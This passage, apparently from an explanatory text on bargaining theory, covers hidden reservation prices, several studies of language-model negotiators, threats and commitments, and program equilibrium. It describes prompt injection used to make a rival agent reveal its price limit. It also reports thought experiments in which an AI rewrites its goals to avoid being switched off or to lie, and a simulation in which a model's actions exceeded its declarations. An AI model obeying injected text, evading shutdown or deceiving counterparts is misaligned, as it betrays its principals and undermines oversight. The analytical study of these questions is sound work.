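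Besides the linear strategies, another equilibrium is for both traders to treat $50 as the only possible price, and to trade whenever the buyer would pay at least that and the seller would accept it. This realises only 75 per cent of the possible gains.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Sealed prices are a crude way to bargain, and one might expect a cleverer procedure to avoid the loss. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can, whether the parties haggle for weeks, hire a mediator or submit to an elaborate auction. Their theorem has these conditions:

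- Each side knows its own reservation price but has only probabilities for the other's, and the two prices are statistically independent.
- Each price can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both sides are rational, care only about their own expected gain and are indifferent to risk.
- Participation is voluntary, so neither side takes part if it expects to lose by it.
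- No outsider puts money in.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the two sides trade if and only if the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Suppose some procedure for selling the bicycle brought about every worthwhile sale. A buyer could still behave as if her reservation price were $1 lower than it is. She would then get whatever a buyer with that lower price gets, plus an extra $1 each time the sale went through, because the bicycle is worth $1 more to her. For honesty to be her best choice, it must give her at least as much. Her expected gain must therefore rise with her reservation price, at a rate equal to her chance of getting the bicycle. If every worthwhile sale happens, a buyer with reservation price *b* has a *b*/100 chance of getting it, so her expected gain must be at least *b*²/200. Averaged over all buyers, this comes to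 $16.67. The same reasoning gives the seller $16.67. Together they would need $33.33, but the sales create only $16.67, so an outsider would have to supply the other half.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated that no procedure could achieve more in this example than the 84 per cent that the linear strategies achieve. Greater skill could bring traders closer to that limit, but not past it while they hid their reservation prices and each pursued its own gain. Talking does not raise the limit, because a buyer who says that $50 is her maximum may be telling the truth, but a buyer who would pay $80 has good reason to say the same.

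The conditions matter because the loss disappears in some common situations. If everyone knows that the seller's reservation price is below $40 and the buyer's is above $60, the two can trade at $50. Each may be unsure how much the other gains, but both know the sale is worthwhile. Competition also reduces the loss. Aldo Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Steven Williams showed in 1994 that it shrinks rapidly as the number of buyers and sellers in a market grows, because a trader who shades its price too far is likely to lose the sale to someone else. Traders who valued each other's gains as much as their own would have no reason to hide what they would accept.

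### When more information makes things worse

Revealing information does not always help. Suppose a seller has a painting that is worth nothing to her, and she will name a single price. The buyer would pay at most either $60 or $100, with equal probability. Asking $60 guarantees a sale, while asking $100 succeeds half the time and so earns $50 on average. She therefore asks $60, and the painting always sells.

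Now suppose that she gets a hint about the buyer's limit and that the hint is right 70 per cent of the time. If it points to $100, asking $100 earns her $70 on average, so she asks that price and loses the sale when the hint is wrong. The better information raises her average earnings from $60 to $65, but 15 per cent of sales now fail, which lowers the combined gain of buyer and seller from $80 to $71.

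Complete disclosure would restore the lost sales in this example, because the seller would always ask for exactly what the buyer could pay. But the buyer would gain nothing, so a buyer with any better alternative would not take part. Where neither side can dictate the price, disclosure leaves them to divide a known surplus, and bargainers can fail at that too, as they did in Osaka when offers were rejected. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that hidden information makes some loss unavoidable for rational traders. They did not show that real traders, who may resent an unequal division once they can see it, would do better under complete disclosure. A market that became less efficient after its traders disclosed everything would therefore not contradict their result.

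### Fifteen thousand sales

Lost gains are much easier to measure in simulated bargaining, because the researcher sets the reservation prices and so knows which sales should have happened. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five language models from 2025 buy from and sell to each other and themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The buyer's reservation price was above the seller's in 400 of the listings and below it in the other 200, where the right outcome was no sale.

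The seller posted a price, the buyer answered, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. They could write each other anything, but only a separate, formal offer was binding. Either side could leave. The table shows how four of the models did in the 400 cases where a sale was worthwhile. The surplus shares are averages over all five opponents and include only completed sales.

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Sales completed as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Sales completed as seller |
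|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

The fifth model, DeepSeek-V3, got 35.1 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and 49.6 per cent as a seller. Sellers mostly came out ahead, probably because they named the first price.

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share and completed the most sales. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then quickly lowered its price, giving up an average of 55 per cent of its remaining margin each round. At that rate, a seller with a reservation price of $100 who opens at $304 would ask $141 after two concessions. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest as a buyer but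 closed the fewest deals, because it also gave up on negotiations sooner.

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that bold openings, measured concessions and patience bring both a larger share and more deals. The results fit that, but five models are a small sample, and o3 may have differed from the rest in other ways that mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stubborn seller and showed the more familiar trade-off, taking a large share of the surplus but losing more sales than any other seller in the table. The prompt advised every model to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so o3 didn't have to discover its approach. The tournament compared how well the models carried out expert advice, and it doesn't show whether they would have worked out how to bargain without it.

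Completion rates above 90 per cent are consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which rules out only perfect efficiency. How much the traders must lose depends on the range of reservation prices. In the bicycle example, the theorem's limit is compatible with traders missing almost half of the worthwhile sales, but the ranges in this market were generous enough that closing most deals took little strategic skill. About 60 per cent of the products in the catalogue came from Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements. For an item listed there at $100, the seller's reservation price was between $30 and $45 and the buyer's was between $20 and $105. A seller who asked for $45 and never lowered the price would have made 89 per cent of the worthwhile sales, and the missed ones would have been worth less than 2 per cent of the total gain.

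Skill had a much larger effect on who got the money. As a seller, o3 took 88.4 per cent of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7 per cent from a copy of itself. Its advantage was largest in the 200 cases where no sale made sense. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own reservation price 11.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 per cent of the time, although the instructions explicitly prohibited this. No other buyer caused such mistakes in more than 0.4 per cent of cases on average, and o3 never got a copy of itself to make one. Getting a seller to go below its own limit is exploitation in the strict sense, but a developer could prevent it with ordinary software that rejects any price beyond the limit.

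Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, versions of Qwen3, to negotiate. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but they completed fewer deals. They then practised against GPT-4.1 and received rewards for good results. After this stage they completed more deals again but lost part of their gain in surplus share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. A developer who wants a tough negotiator can evidently train an accommodating one by mistake.

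### Warm agents and dominant agents

Bergemann's models all had the same instructions, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, gave one model many different instructions. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o mini. Every agent then negotiated with every other in three settings: the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The 2025 version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the 2026 *PNAS* version covers more than 180,000.

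In the chair sale, one side's gain is the other's loss. The lease and the job offer involve several issues, so both sides can gain if each gives way on what matters less to it. For example, a tenant might accept a higher rent in return for moving in earlier. To find such trades, the parties have to learn what the other side cares about, which is also private information.

The researchers had another language model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth, defined as friendliness and interest in the other side's needs. Agents with warmer prompts left a better impression on their counterparts and reached agreement more often. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points overall. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and agents with dominant, assertive prompts claimed more.

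The figures suggest, but do not quite establish, that friendliness leads to more agreements on worse terms. Suppose a cold agent makes six deals worth 10 points each and fails to agree with four tougher opponents. A warm agent makes the same six deals and also gets three of the tougher opponents to accept deals worth 4 points each to it. The warm agent earns 72 points and the cold one 60, yet the warm agent averages 8 points per deal instead of 10. Its average is lower because it made deals in cases where the cold agent got nothing. Real warm agents may well have conceded more too, but testing this would require comparing deals with the same opponents.

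It's also unclear whether warmth itself made the difference. Nobody assigned the prompts at random, so people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written more careful ones. Each agent also faced another copy of GPT-4o mini, which may respond well to politeness. There is some evidence that people would react similarly. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people negotiated with the agents, and their ratings of the experience correlated at 0.54 with the agents' ratings.

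If warm agents do reach more agreements, this suggests that the others were well short of the theoretical limit. Warmth could help bargainers who break off talks needlessly or never ask what the other side wants. It could not help two ideal bargainers already at that limit, because being friendly does not prove a bargainer's reservation price.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that some tactics not covered by negotiation theory worked on AI agents. One is *prompt injection*, in which a message contains text that the other model treats as an instruction. For example, a buyer's message might tell the seller's agent to state the lowest price it would accept. The theory of private information assumes that each side can keep its limit secret, but an AI agent cannot do so if it follows instructions in the other side's messages. If the buyer learns the seller's limit this way, the sale becomes more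 likely, and the buyer can keep nearly all of the surplus.

### Comparisons with people

Ranking language models against each other does not show how they compare with human negotiators. *PieArena* (2026) used scenarios from a business school negotiation course. Students who had taken the course for a semester and received extra coaching immediately beforehand did no better than GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and sometimes did worse. These students are a more demanding standard than the general public, but a less demanding one than professional negotiators. The models also differed in how often they lied and how accurately they calculated, which their final scores alone did not show.

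Crystal Qian and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and programs built on Bayesian statistics in the same bargaining game with more than two players. The Bayesian programs proposed aggressive trades, which other players often refused, but the programs still gained the most. People and language models gained about the same amount, but in different ways. The language models made cautious, generous proposals that other language models usually accepted. People's proposals followed ordinary ideas of fairness and were refused more often.

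Equal totals can therefore hide a weakness. A generous proposer does well among other generous proposers, but a tougher opponent could take its concessions and offer none in return, much as o3 did with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success of the Bayesian programs also suggests that the frequent refusals are compatible with good bargaining. The theory of hidden reservation prices predicts that a rational bargainer will lose some good deals, so an agent whose offers are almost never refused is probably giving too much away.

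### Two markets at Anthropic

All of these studies used invented reservation prices, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, which posted offers and haggled on the office's messaging system without consulting them again. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

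Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The participants didn't know this. Because the models were assigned at random, differences between the Opus and Haiku groups are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations from Vaccaro's competition.

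People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, $20.05. In the most striking case, the same person's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates are less reliable than the random assignment of models suggests, because the sales that took place were not random. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

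How the owners told their agents to bargain made no detectable difference. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interview. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent did not pay less.

Anthropic also reports that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for deals that Opus had made. But the scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so the average would be near 4 whether all the deals were fair or equal numbers were unfair in each direction. The rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could as easily be chance as a real preference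 that 28 people are too few to confirm. It's plausible that people did not notice the disadvantage, but also that some noticed and didn't mind, since a few dollars per deal may have mattered less to them than whether they liked what they bought.

The buyer paid the extra $2.68 that an Opus seller received. If everyone switched to Opus, that advantage would disappear, just as o3 lost much of its advantage when it bargained with itself. The two additional deals could benefit the market if weaker agents would have missed them. Or the Opus agents may have got to the best items first, in which case other people made two fewer deals. The comparison between people does not distinguish these two possibilities. Running all-Opus and all-Haiku markets side by side would be a better test, provided the researchers also knew what each item was worth to everyone.

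That last requirement is hard to meet with real belongings. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books to test how well the agent understood their taste. The agent put pairs of these books in the same order as its owner 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

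The agents traded well given what they knew. The market fell short of its potential mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. When the researchers reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

In Project Swap, the agents lacked information about their owners' tastes, whereas a seller in the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem knows her reservation price exactly and gains by concealing it from the buyer. An agent that knows little about its owner's taste can bargain perfectly and still get the wrong book, even though the owner has no reason to conceal anything from it. A longer interview, or access to the owner's past purchases, would reduce this loss. It would not reduce the loss caused by bargainers hiding their reservation prices, because an agent that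 knows exactly what its owner would pay has more to hide from the other agent.

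## Commitments, threats and feigned irrationality

A *commitment* is a binding restriction on one's own later choices that others can see. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for a bicycle but uses a software agent that cannot bid above $50, and lets the seller inspect its code. The agent has no higher limit to hide. A seller who would accept $40 then does best to sell for $50 or less, so the buyer gains by making higher bids impossible. The economist Thomas Schelling explored such moves in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

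### Throwing away the steering wheel

Suppose in a game of chicken, Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben watches. She can now only drive straight, so Ben gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if they crash. He swerves, and Ann gets 5 instead of the 5/3 she could expect in the mixed equilibrium.

A lone traveller choosing among bridges gains nothing by burning one, because she could just avoid it. Ann gains by giving up the chance to swerve because Ben sees that she has done so and changes how he drives. If he isn't looking, he drives as he would have anyway, and she has lost an option for nothing.

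In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player commits to cooperating, the other does best by defecting. A conditional commitment works better. If one player moves second and has bound itself to copy the first mover's choice, the first mover gets a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates and both get 3.

### What makes a threat credible

A threat is *credible* if the threatener would want to carry it out when the time came. Suppose Ann demands $40 from Ben and threatens to sue him if he refuses. Suing would cost her $30 in fees and win her $20, while Ben would lose $50 in damages and fees. Once he has refused, suing would leave her $10 worse off, so a rational Ann would drop the matter, and Ben can ignore her threat.

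But if Ann has already paid her lawyer a $30 fee that she can't get back, suing gains her $20. The threat is now credible. Ben would rather pay $40 than lose $50, and Ann finishes $10 ahead after the fee.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, add that a blackmailer's victim must expect harm if and only if the victim refuses. Let *p* be the probability of harm after a refusal, *q* the probability of harm after payment, *H* the size of the harm and *D* the demand. A victim who cares only about the expected loss will pay if

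(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *D*

Ben faces a harm of $50 and a demand of $40, so he pays only if refusing makes the lawsuit at least 80 percentage points more likely. If he doesn't believe Ann, he thinks a lawsuit is too unlikely even if he refuses. If he doesn't understand her, he thinks it is equally likely whether or not he pays. And a program that rejects every demand will reject hers regardless of the amounts. In each case Ann has paid $30 for a lawyer to win $20. Hiring the lawyer in advance is worthwhile only if Ben gives in more than half the time, so Ann needs to know what kind of opponent he is before she threatens him.

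### Being irrational, seeming irrational and committing

If Ben sees a car weaving towards him, the driver may be too drunk to notice him. She may be sober and acting drunk, with a plan to swerve at the last moment. Or she may be sober and have locked the steering. If Ben can't tell, he will treat all three drivers alike, and if he swerves, the driver gets a payoff of 5 in every case.

If Ben keeps going, the actor swerves and gets 1, while the drunk and the driver with the locked steering crash. The drunk is irrational, because she would have preferred to swerve if she had been able to think about it. The driver who locked her steering made a rational choice if she had good reason to expect Ben to give way, although she will regret it when she sees that he won't. The actor is rational throughout and risks the least, so Ben should suspect that most drivers who seem reckless are acting.

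### Stubborn bargainers and their imitators

A small chance that a partner is an irrational cooperator can lead rational players to cooperate. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, applied a similar idea to stubbornness. They took a bargaining game like Rubinstein's, in which both players know what they are dividing, and added a small chance that each player is stubborn, meaning that it demands a certain share and never accepts less.

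Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 and each demands 60. Each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is stubborn. A rational player can concede at once and take 40, or pretend to be stubborn and hope that the other concedes first. If payoffs lose a tenth of their value each day, a player who waits a day loses about 4 but gains 20 if the other concedes. The loss and the expected gain balance if the other concedes at a rate of 20 per cent a day, and in equilibrium both rational players randomise at that rate.

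Each day without a concession makes a player look more stubborn. The probability that Ann is truly stubborn rises from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent after 10 days and 55 per cent after 20. By day 23 any rational player has given in. Pretending to be stubborn gains a rational player nothing, since the expected payoff is 40, the same as from conceding at the start. An immediate even split would have given each player 50. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares the model to a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer losses until one quits.

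A more modest demand can strengthen a bargainer's position. If Ben asks for 55 while Ann asks for 60, Ann has more to lose by waiting, because conceding would get her 45. In equilibrium, a rational Ben must therefore concede at a faster rate to keep her in the contest, which makes each day he holds out stronger evidence that he is stubborn. To make up for this, Ann must concede at the very start about 40 per cent of the time. Ben then expects 46 and Ann 45, so both do better than when they each demanded 60.

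If the chance of stubbornness were one in a million, Ann would give in at once 78 per cent of the time. Abreu and Gul proved that delay disappears as this chance approaches zero. If the players can also choose among many stubborn demands to imitate, the more patient player gets the larger share. With daily discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, that player gets about 67 of the 100, as in Rubinstein's game with very rapid offers.

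Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) tested the model in a laboratory experiment, and their subjects did imitate the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced. A company that released a few truly inflexible negotiating agents could, in theory, improve the bargaining position of every agent that looks like them.

### The madman strategy

A threatener can also try to seem unstable enough to carry out a threat that would ruin both sides. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) connects this tactic with Schelling's "rationality of irrationality" and President Nixon's "madman theory".

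The inequality for threats shows a weakness of this strategy. Looking mad raises *p*, the chance of harm after a refusal, but it also raises *q*, the chance of harm after payment. Suppose Ben thinks a madman will attack him 90 per cent of the time if he refuses and 30 per cent of the time even if he pays. Paying then reduces the risk by only 60 percentage points. If the attack would cost him $50, that reduction is worth $30, so he won't pay $40. If the threatener had seemed calm and reliable, with probabilities of 90 and 0 per cent, Ben would have paid. To be effective, a madman must therefore appear out of control only when people refuse him.

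Ben may also avoid the madman or attack him first. A reputation for madness drives away partners in ordinary deals, where both sides have to trust each other.

### Commitment races

If the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, both drivers have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who choose entirely by consequences may compete to commit first. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating, and it gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would have worse consequences. Ann is ahead if Ben learns of her commitment before he has made his own, regardless of clock time.

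In chicken, daring has a higher expected payoff than swerving if the other driver will swerve with a probability above 1/3, and the two are equal at 1/3. Suppose neither driver can see whether the other has committed, and each believes there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will swerve. Both make the best choice given their beliefs, which is to throw away their steering wheels, and they crash.

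In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash share as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky share. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as an attack, and they go to war. If they had merely insisted on incompatible shares, they would have walked away with nothing, but because they also committed to punishing bullies, they hurt each other as well.

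Kokotajlo argues that a system clever enough to be dangerous might still fail to foresee this, because the reward for committing early pushes agents to commit before they have thought the matter through. As a group they would do better to learn more first, but each gains by committing while the others are still learning. He also argues that brutal threats could be more common among AI systems than they are among people today, because people can't bind themselves as firmly as a program that rewrites its own code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputation.

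Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. The race depends on commitments that are hard to undo and that others can see before making their own, so an agent that nobody can observe has no reason to rush. Some have proposed that commitments become binding only after a delay, so that agents who discover a clash can back out. The two drivers would then have time to notice that both have committed, but each would still want the other to back out, so they would be playing chicken again.

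### Refusing to give in

Ben can also commit himself by making it known that he never pays when someone threatens him. If Ann learns this before she hires the lawyer, she expects to lose $10 by suing, so she leaves him alone. Some people therefore think a rational agent should adopt a general policy of ignoring threats. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could publicly change its goals so that giving in to blackmail would be extremely bad by its own standards.

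The policy fails against anyone who has committed already or who doesn't think about how Ben will respond. If Ann has paid the lawyer before she hears of it, she sues, and Ben loses $50 instead of $40. Suppose the policy deters a fraction *d* of the people who would otherwise threaten him. He then loses *H*(1 − *d*) on average instead of *D*, so the policy is worthwhile if

*d* > 1 − *D*/*H*

If the threatened harm is $50 and the demand is $40, a policy of refusing breaks even when it deters one threatener in five. If the harm were $1,000, it would have to deter 96 per cent. Refusing is therefore a good policy towards petty extortionists, but dangerous towards someone who can do enormous damage and might be too stupid, or too firmly committed, to be deterred.

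Giving in to a threat whenever doing so has a positive expected value also has absurd consequences. Miller and colleagues discuss *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger threatens an astronomically large harm. Even if the stranger has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being able to carry it out, the harm can be large enough that an agent maximising its expected payoff would pay. An AI might therefore want to make itself immune to such threats.

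Threats are also hard to define. As Miller and colleagues point out, an opponent who won't accept less than $80 of a $100 surplus seems close to a blackmailer. But another opponent may reasonably ask for $50. A barista also withholds a $3.95 coffee until the customer pays, so an AI that refused all such demands could not trade.

One possible test is to ask what the other side would have done if it had known from the start that Ben would refuse. The barista would still have kept the coffee. Ann would never have hired the lawyer, so her lawsuit is a threat. But if she had a good case and expected to win $80, she would sue him anyway, and Ben would be wise to settle. To apply the test, he has to know how strong she thinks her case is, which is private information that she has every reason to misstate. The test also doesn't say how to divide a surplus, so two agents who both refuse threats may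 still disagree about whether a demand for $80 is one. (Agents that can read each other's code could make their commitments depend on it.)

### Changing one's own goals

For an AI, the most thorough commitment might be to change what it wants. This seems to conflict with a common view in AI safety that an intelligent system would protect its goals. A system that wants paperclips, for example, expects to make fewer of them if it starts wanting something else. Miller and colleagues argue that such a system would still change its goals under three conditions. The change must look worthwhile by its current goals, how other agents treat it must matter, and those agents must be able to see at least part of what it wants.

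In one example, a paperclip-making AI predicts that its programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and they know this. So it rewrites its goals to give half the weight to the programmers' wishes, which makes the promise credible because the AI now has a reason to keep it. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

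The same method works for less friendly purposes. An AI that must split $100 could change its own preferences so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80, and a rational opponent would then settle for $20. Two such AIs would get nothing from each other. Suppose a fraction *f* of all bargainers insist on $80, while the rest accept $20 from them and split evenly with each other. Insisting earns 80(1 − *f*) dollars on average and being flexible earns 50 − 30*f*, so insisting pays better as long as *f* is below 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, everyone averages $32, compared with $50 if nobody had changed their preferences.

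An AI also would not always want to make itself incapable of lying. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and merely raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI known to be incapable of lying would announce that a strong castle is strong, so its silence would reveal a weak one. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 3 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 5 on average and a known liar loses 3.

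Other agents would have good reason to doubt any change of goals, because the AI gains most by pretending to change or by hiding a program that will later restore its old goals. It could also rewrite itself again after breaking a promise, which makes its reputation a weaker guarantee. A sequence of changes can also end badly by the standard of its original goals. In another example, a paperclip-maker agrees to value thumbtacks as well in order to win an ally. It later meets a powerful AI that hates paperclips and, acting on its new goals, agrees to hate them too.

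No one has shown an existing system bargaining this way, and the argument is a series of thought experiments. But it does weaken the assumption that an advanced AI would have one fixed set of payoffs. An opponent trying to predict the AI would have to consider which goals it might adopt in order to deal with that opponent.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne tested how language models handle threats by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, declared an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the declaration. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender (scored −95) to all-out nuclear war (scored 1,000). The models received descriptions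 of the options but not the scores.

Only the last two columns of the table include games between two copies of the same model. An action counts as matching if its score was within 50 points of the declared one.

| Model | Won without deadline | Won with deadline | Action matched declaration | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 97 points |
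| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 149 points |

Claude did what it had declared in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but went further than declared in 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. Payne interprets this as building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Grouping the results by action exaggerates the pattern, though, because an extreme action leaves far more room for the declaration to have been milder. The declarations were also not binding, so they were not commitments in Schelling's sense. According to the study's appendix, the rival saw each declaration only after the turn was over, so a false one could mislead the rival only about later turns.

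The models' forecasts were fairly good as long as the rival kept behaving as before. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its rivals came to expect this. In a game with a 20-turn deadline, it had mostly held back for 18 turns, so Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple nuclear strikes, which the simulation's accident rule, which sometimes replaces an action with a more extreme one, turned into a full nuclear war. Gemini had extrapolated from GPT-5.2's past behavior without allowing for how an approaching deadline changes a losing player's incentives. This is the same mistake as expecting a partner to cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma because it cooperated in every earlier round.

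Gemini came closest to the madman strategy. It described unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, compared with 14 per cent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. It won only four of its 12 games against other models, and opponents rated its declarations "not credible" more than twice as often as those of the other two models. This fits the theory, but the prompt described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures, so the models may have been acting out that role. One passage Payne quotes about the uses of a reputation for unpredictability comes from a game between two copies of Claude.

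Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The first figure counts every action scored at 450 or more, including threats to destroy cities as well as actual strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

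Threats seldom made the other side back down. The rival de-escalated after 27 per cent of the 285 explicit conditional threats and after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions, which include warnings. For actions scored at 450 or more, the main text gives a rate of 18 per cent and the appendix gives 14. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but he gives no rate of de-escalation after milder actions, so it isn't clear whether the threats had any effect. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the conditional threats and often failed to follow through. Claude made 34 and usually acted on them, but its threats succeeded only slightly more often, at 29 per cent against 27.

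The rules may explain much of the escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A player who conceded therefore lost ground unless the rival conceded as much. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that they would lose their allies if they backed down. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) goes further and deliberately makes launching the best move, to test whether the prompt's wording changes a model's choice. In such a game, a model that holds back departs from its best response. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) varies the wording of its scenarios, for instance by describing a threat to national survival, to measure how much this affects escalation.

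Another explanation, from Panda and Reddie (2026) in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, is that the published writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from is mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie add that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave.

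League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much less escalation in their own game. When AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely, they found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in how players got their goals and how they chose their moves. They propose running a single model through the same crisis a few hundred times while varying these two features separately.

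## Agents that can read or resemble each other

In the simulated nuclear crises, each model had to predict its rival's next move from past moves and non-binding declarations. Two computer programs could in principle do better, because each could read the other's code before acting. They might also be copies of the same program, and then each one's own choice would be evidence about the other. People can't do either of these things, but institutions come a little closer. For example, a government that publishes a law against negotiating with terrorists reveals part of how it will decide.

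### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could gain by submitting a different one. (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to an article that J. V. Howard published in 1988.)

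Suppose Ann and Ben face a prisoner's dilemma and both submit the following program: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although they play only once. The usual argument for defection doesn't apply here because it assumes that Ann's choice can't affect Ben's, and Ben's program chooses its move by reading hers.

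Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any payoffs that the players could reach by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. The result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games and allows just as many outcomes, but it doesn't require patient players or a second round. For example, Ann's program could always cooperate while Ben's cooperates 60 per cent of the time, which gives her 1.8 and him 3.8. She can't do better by switching, because any other program would give her at most 1.

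Requiring identical code can prevent cooperation over trivial differences. If Ben's program contains an extra space, both programs defect. They also defect if he writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", which means the same thing. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would include only those they had thought of. Searching the opponent's code for signs that it will cooperate is even less reliable. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

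### Proving that the other will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses logic instead of matching. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

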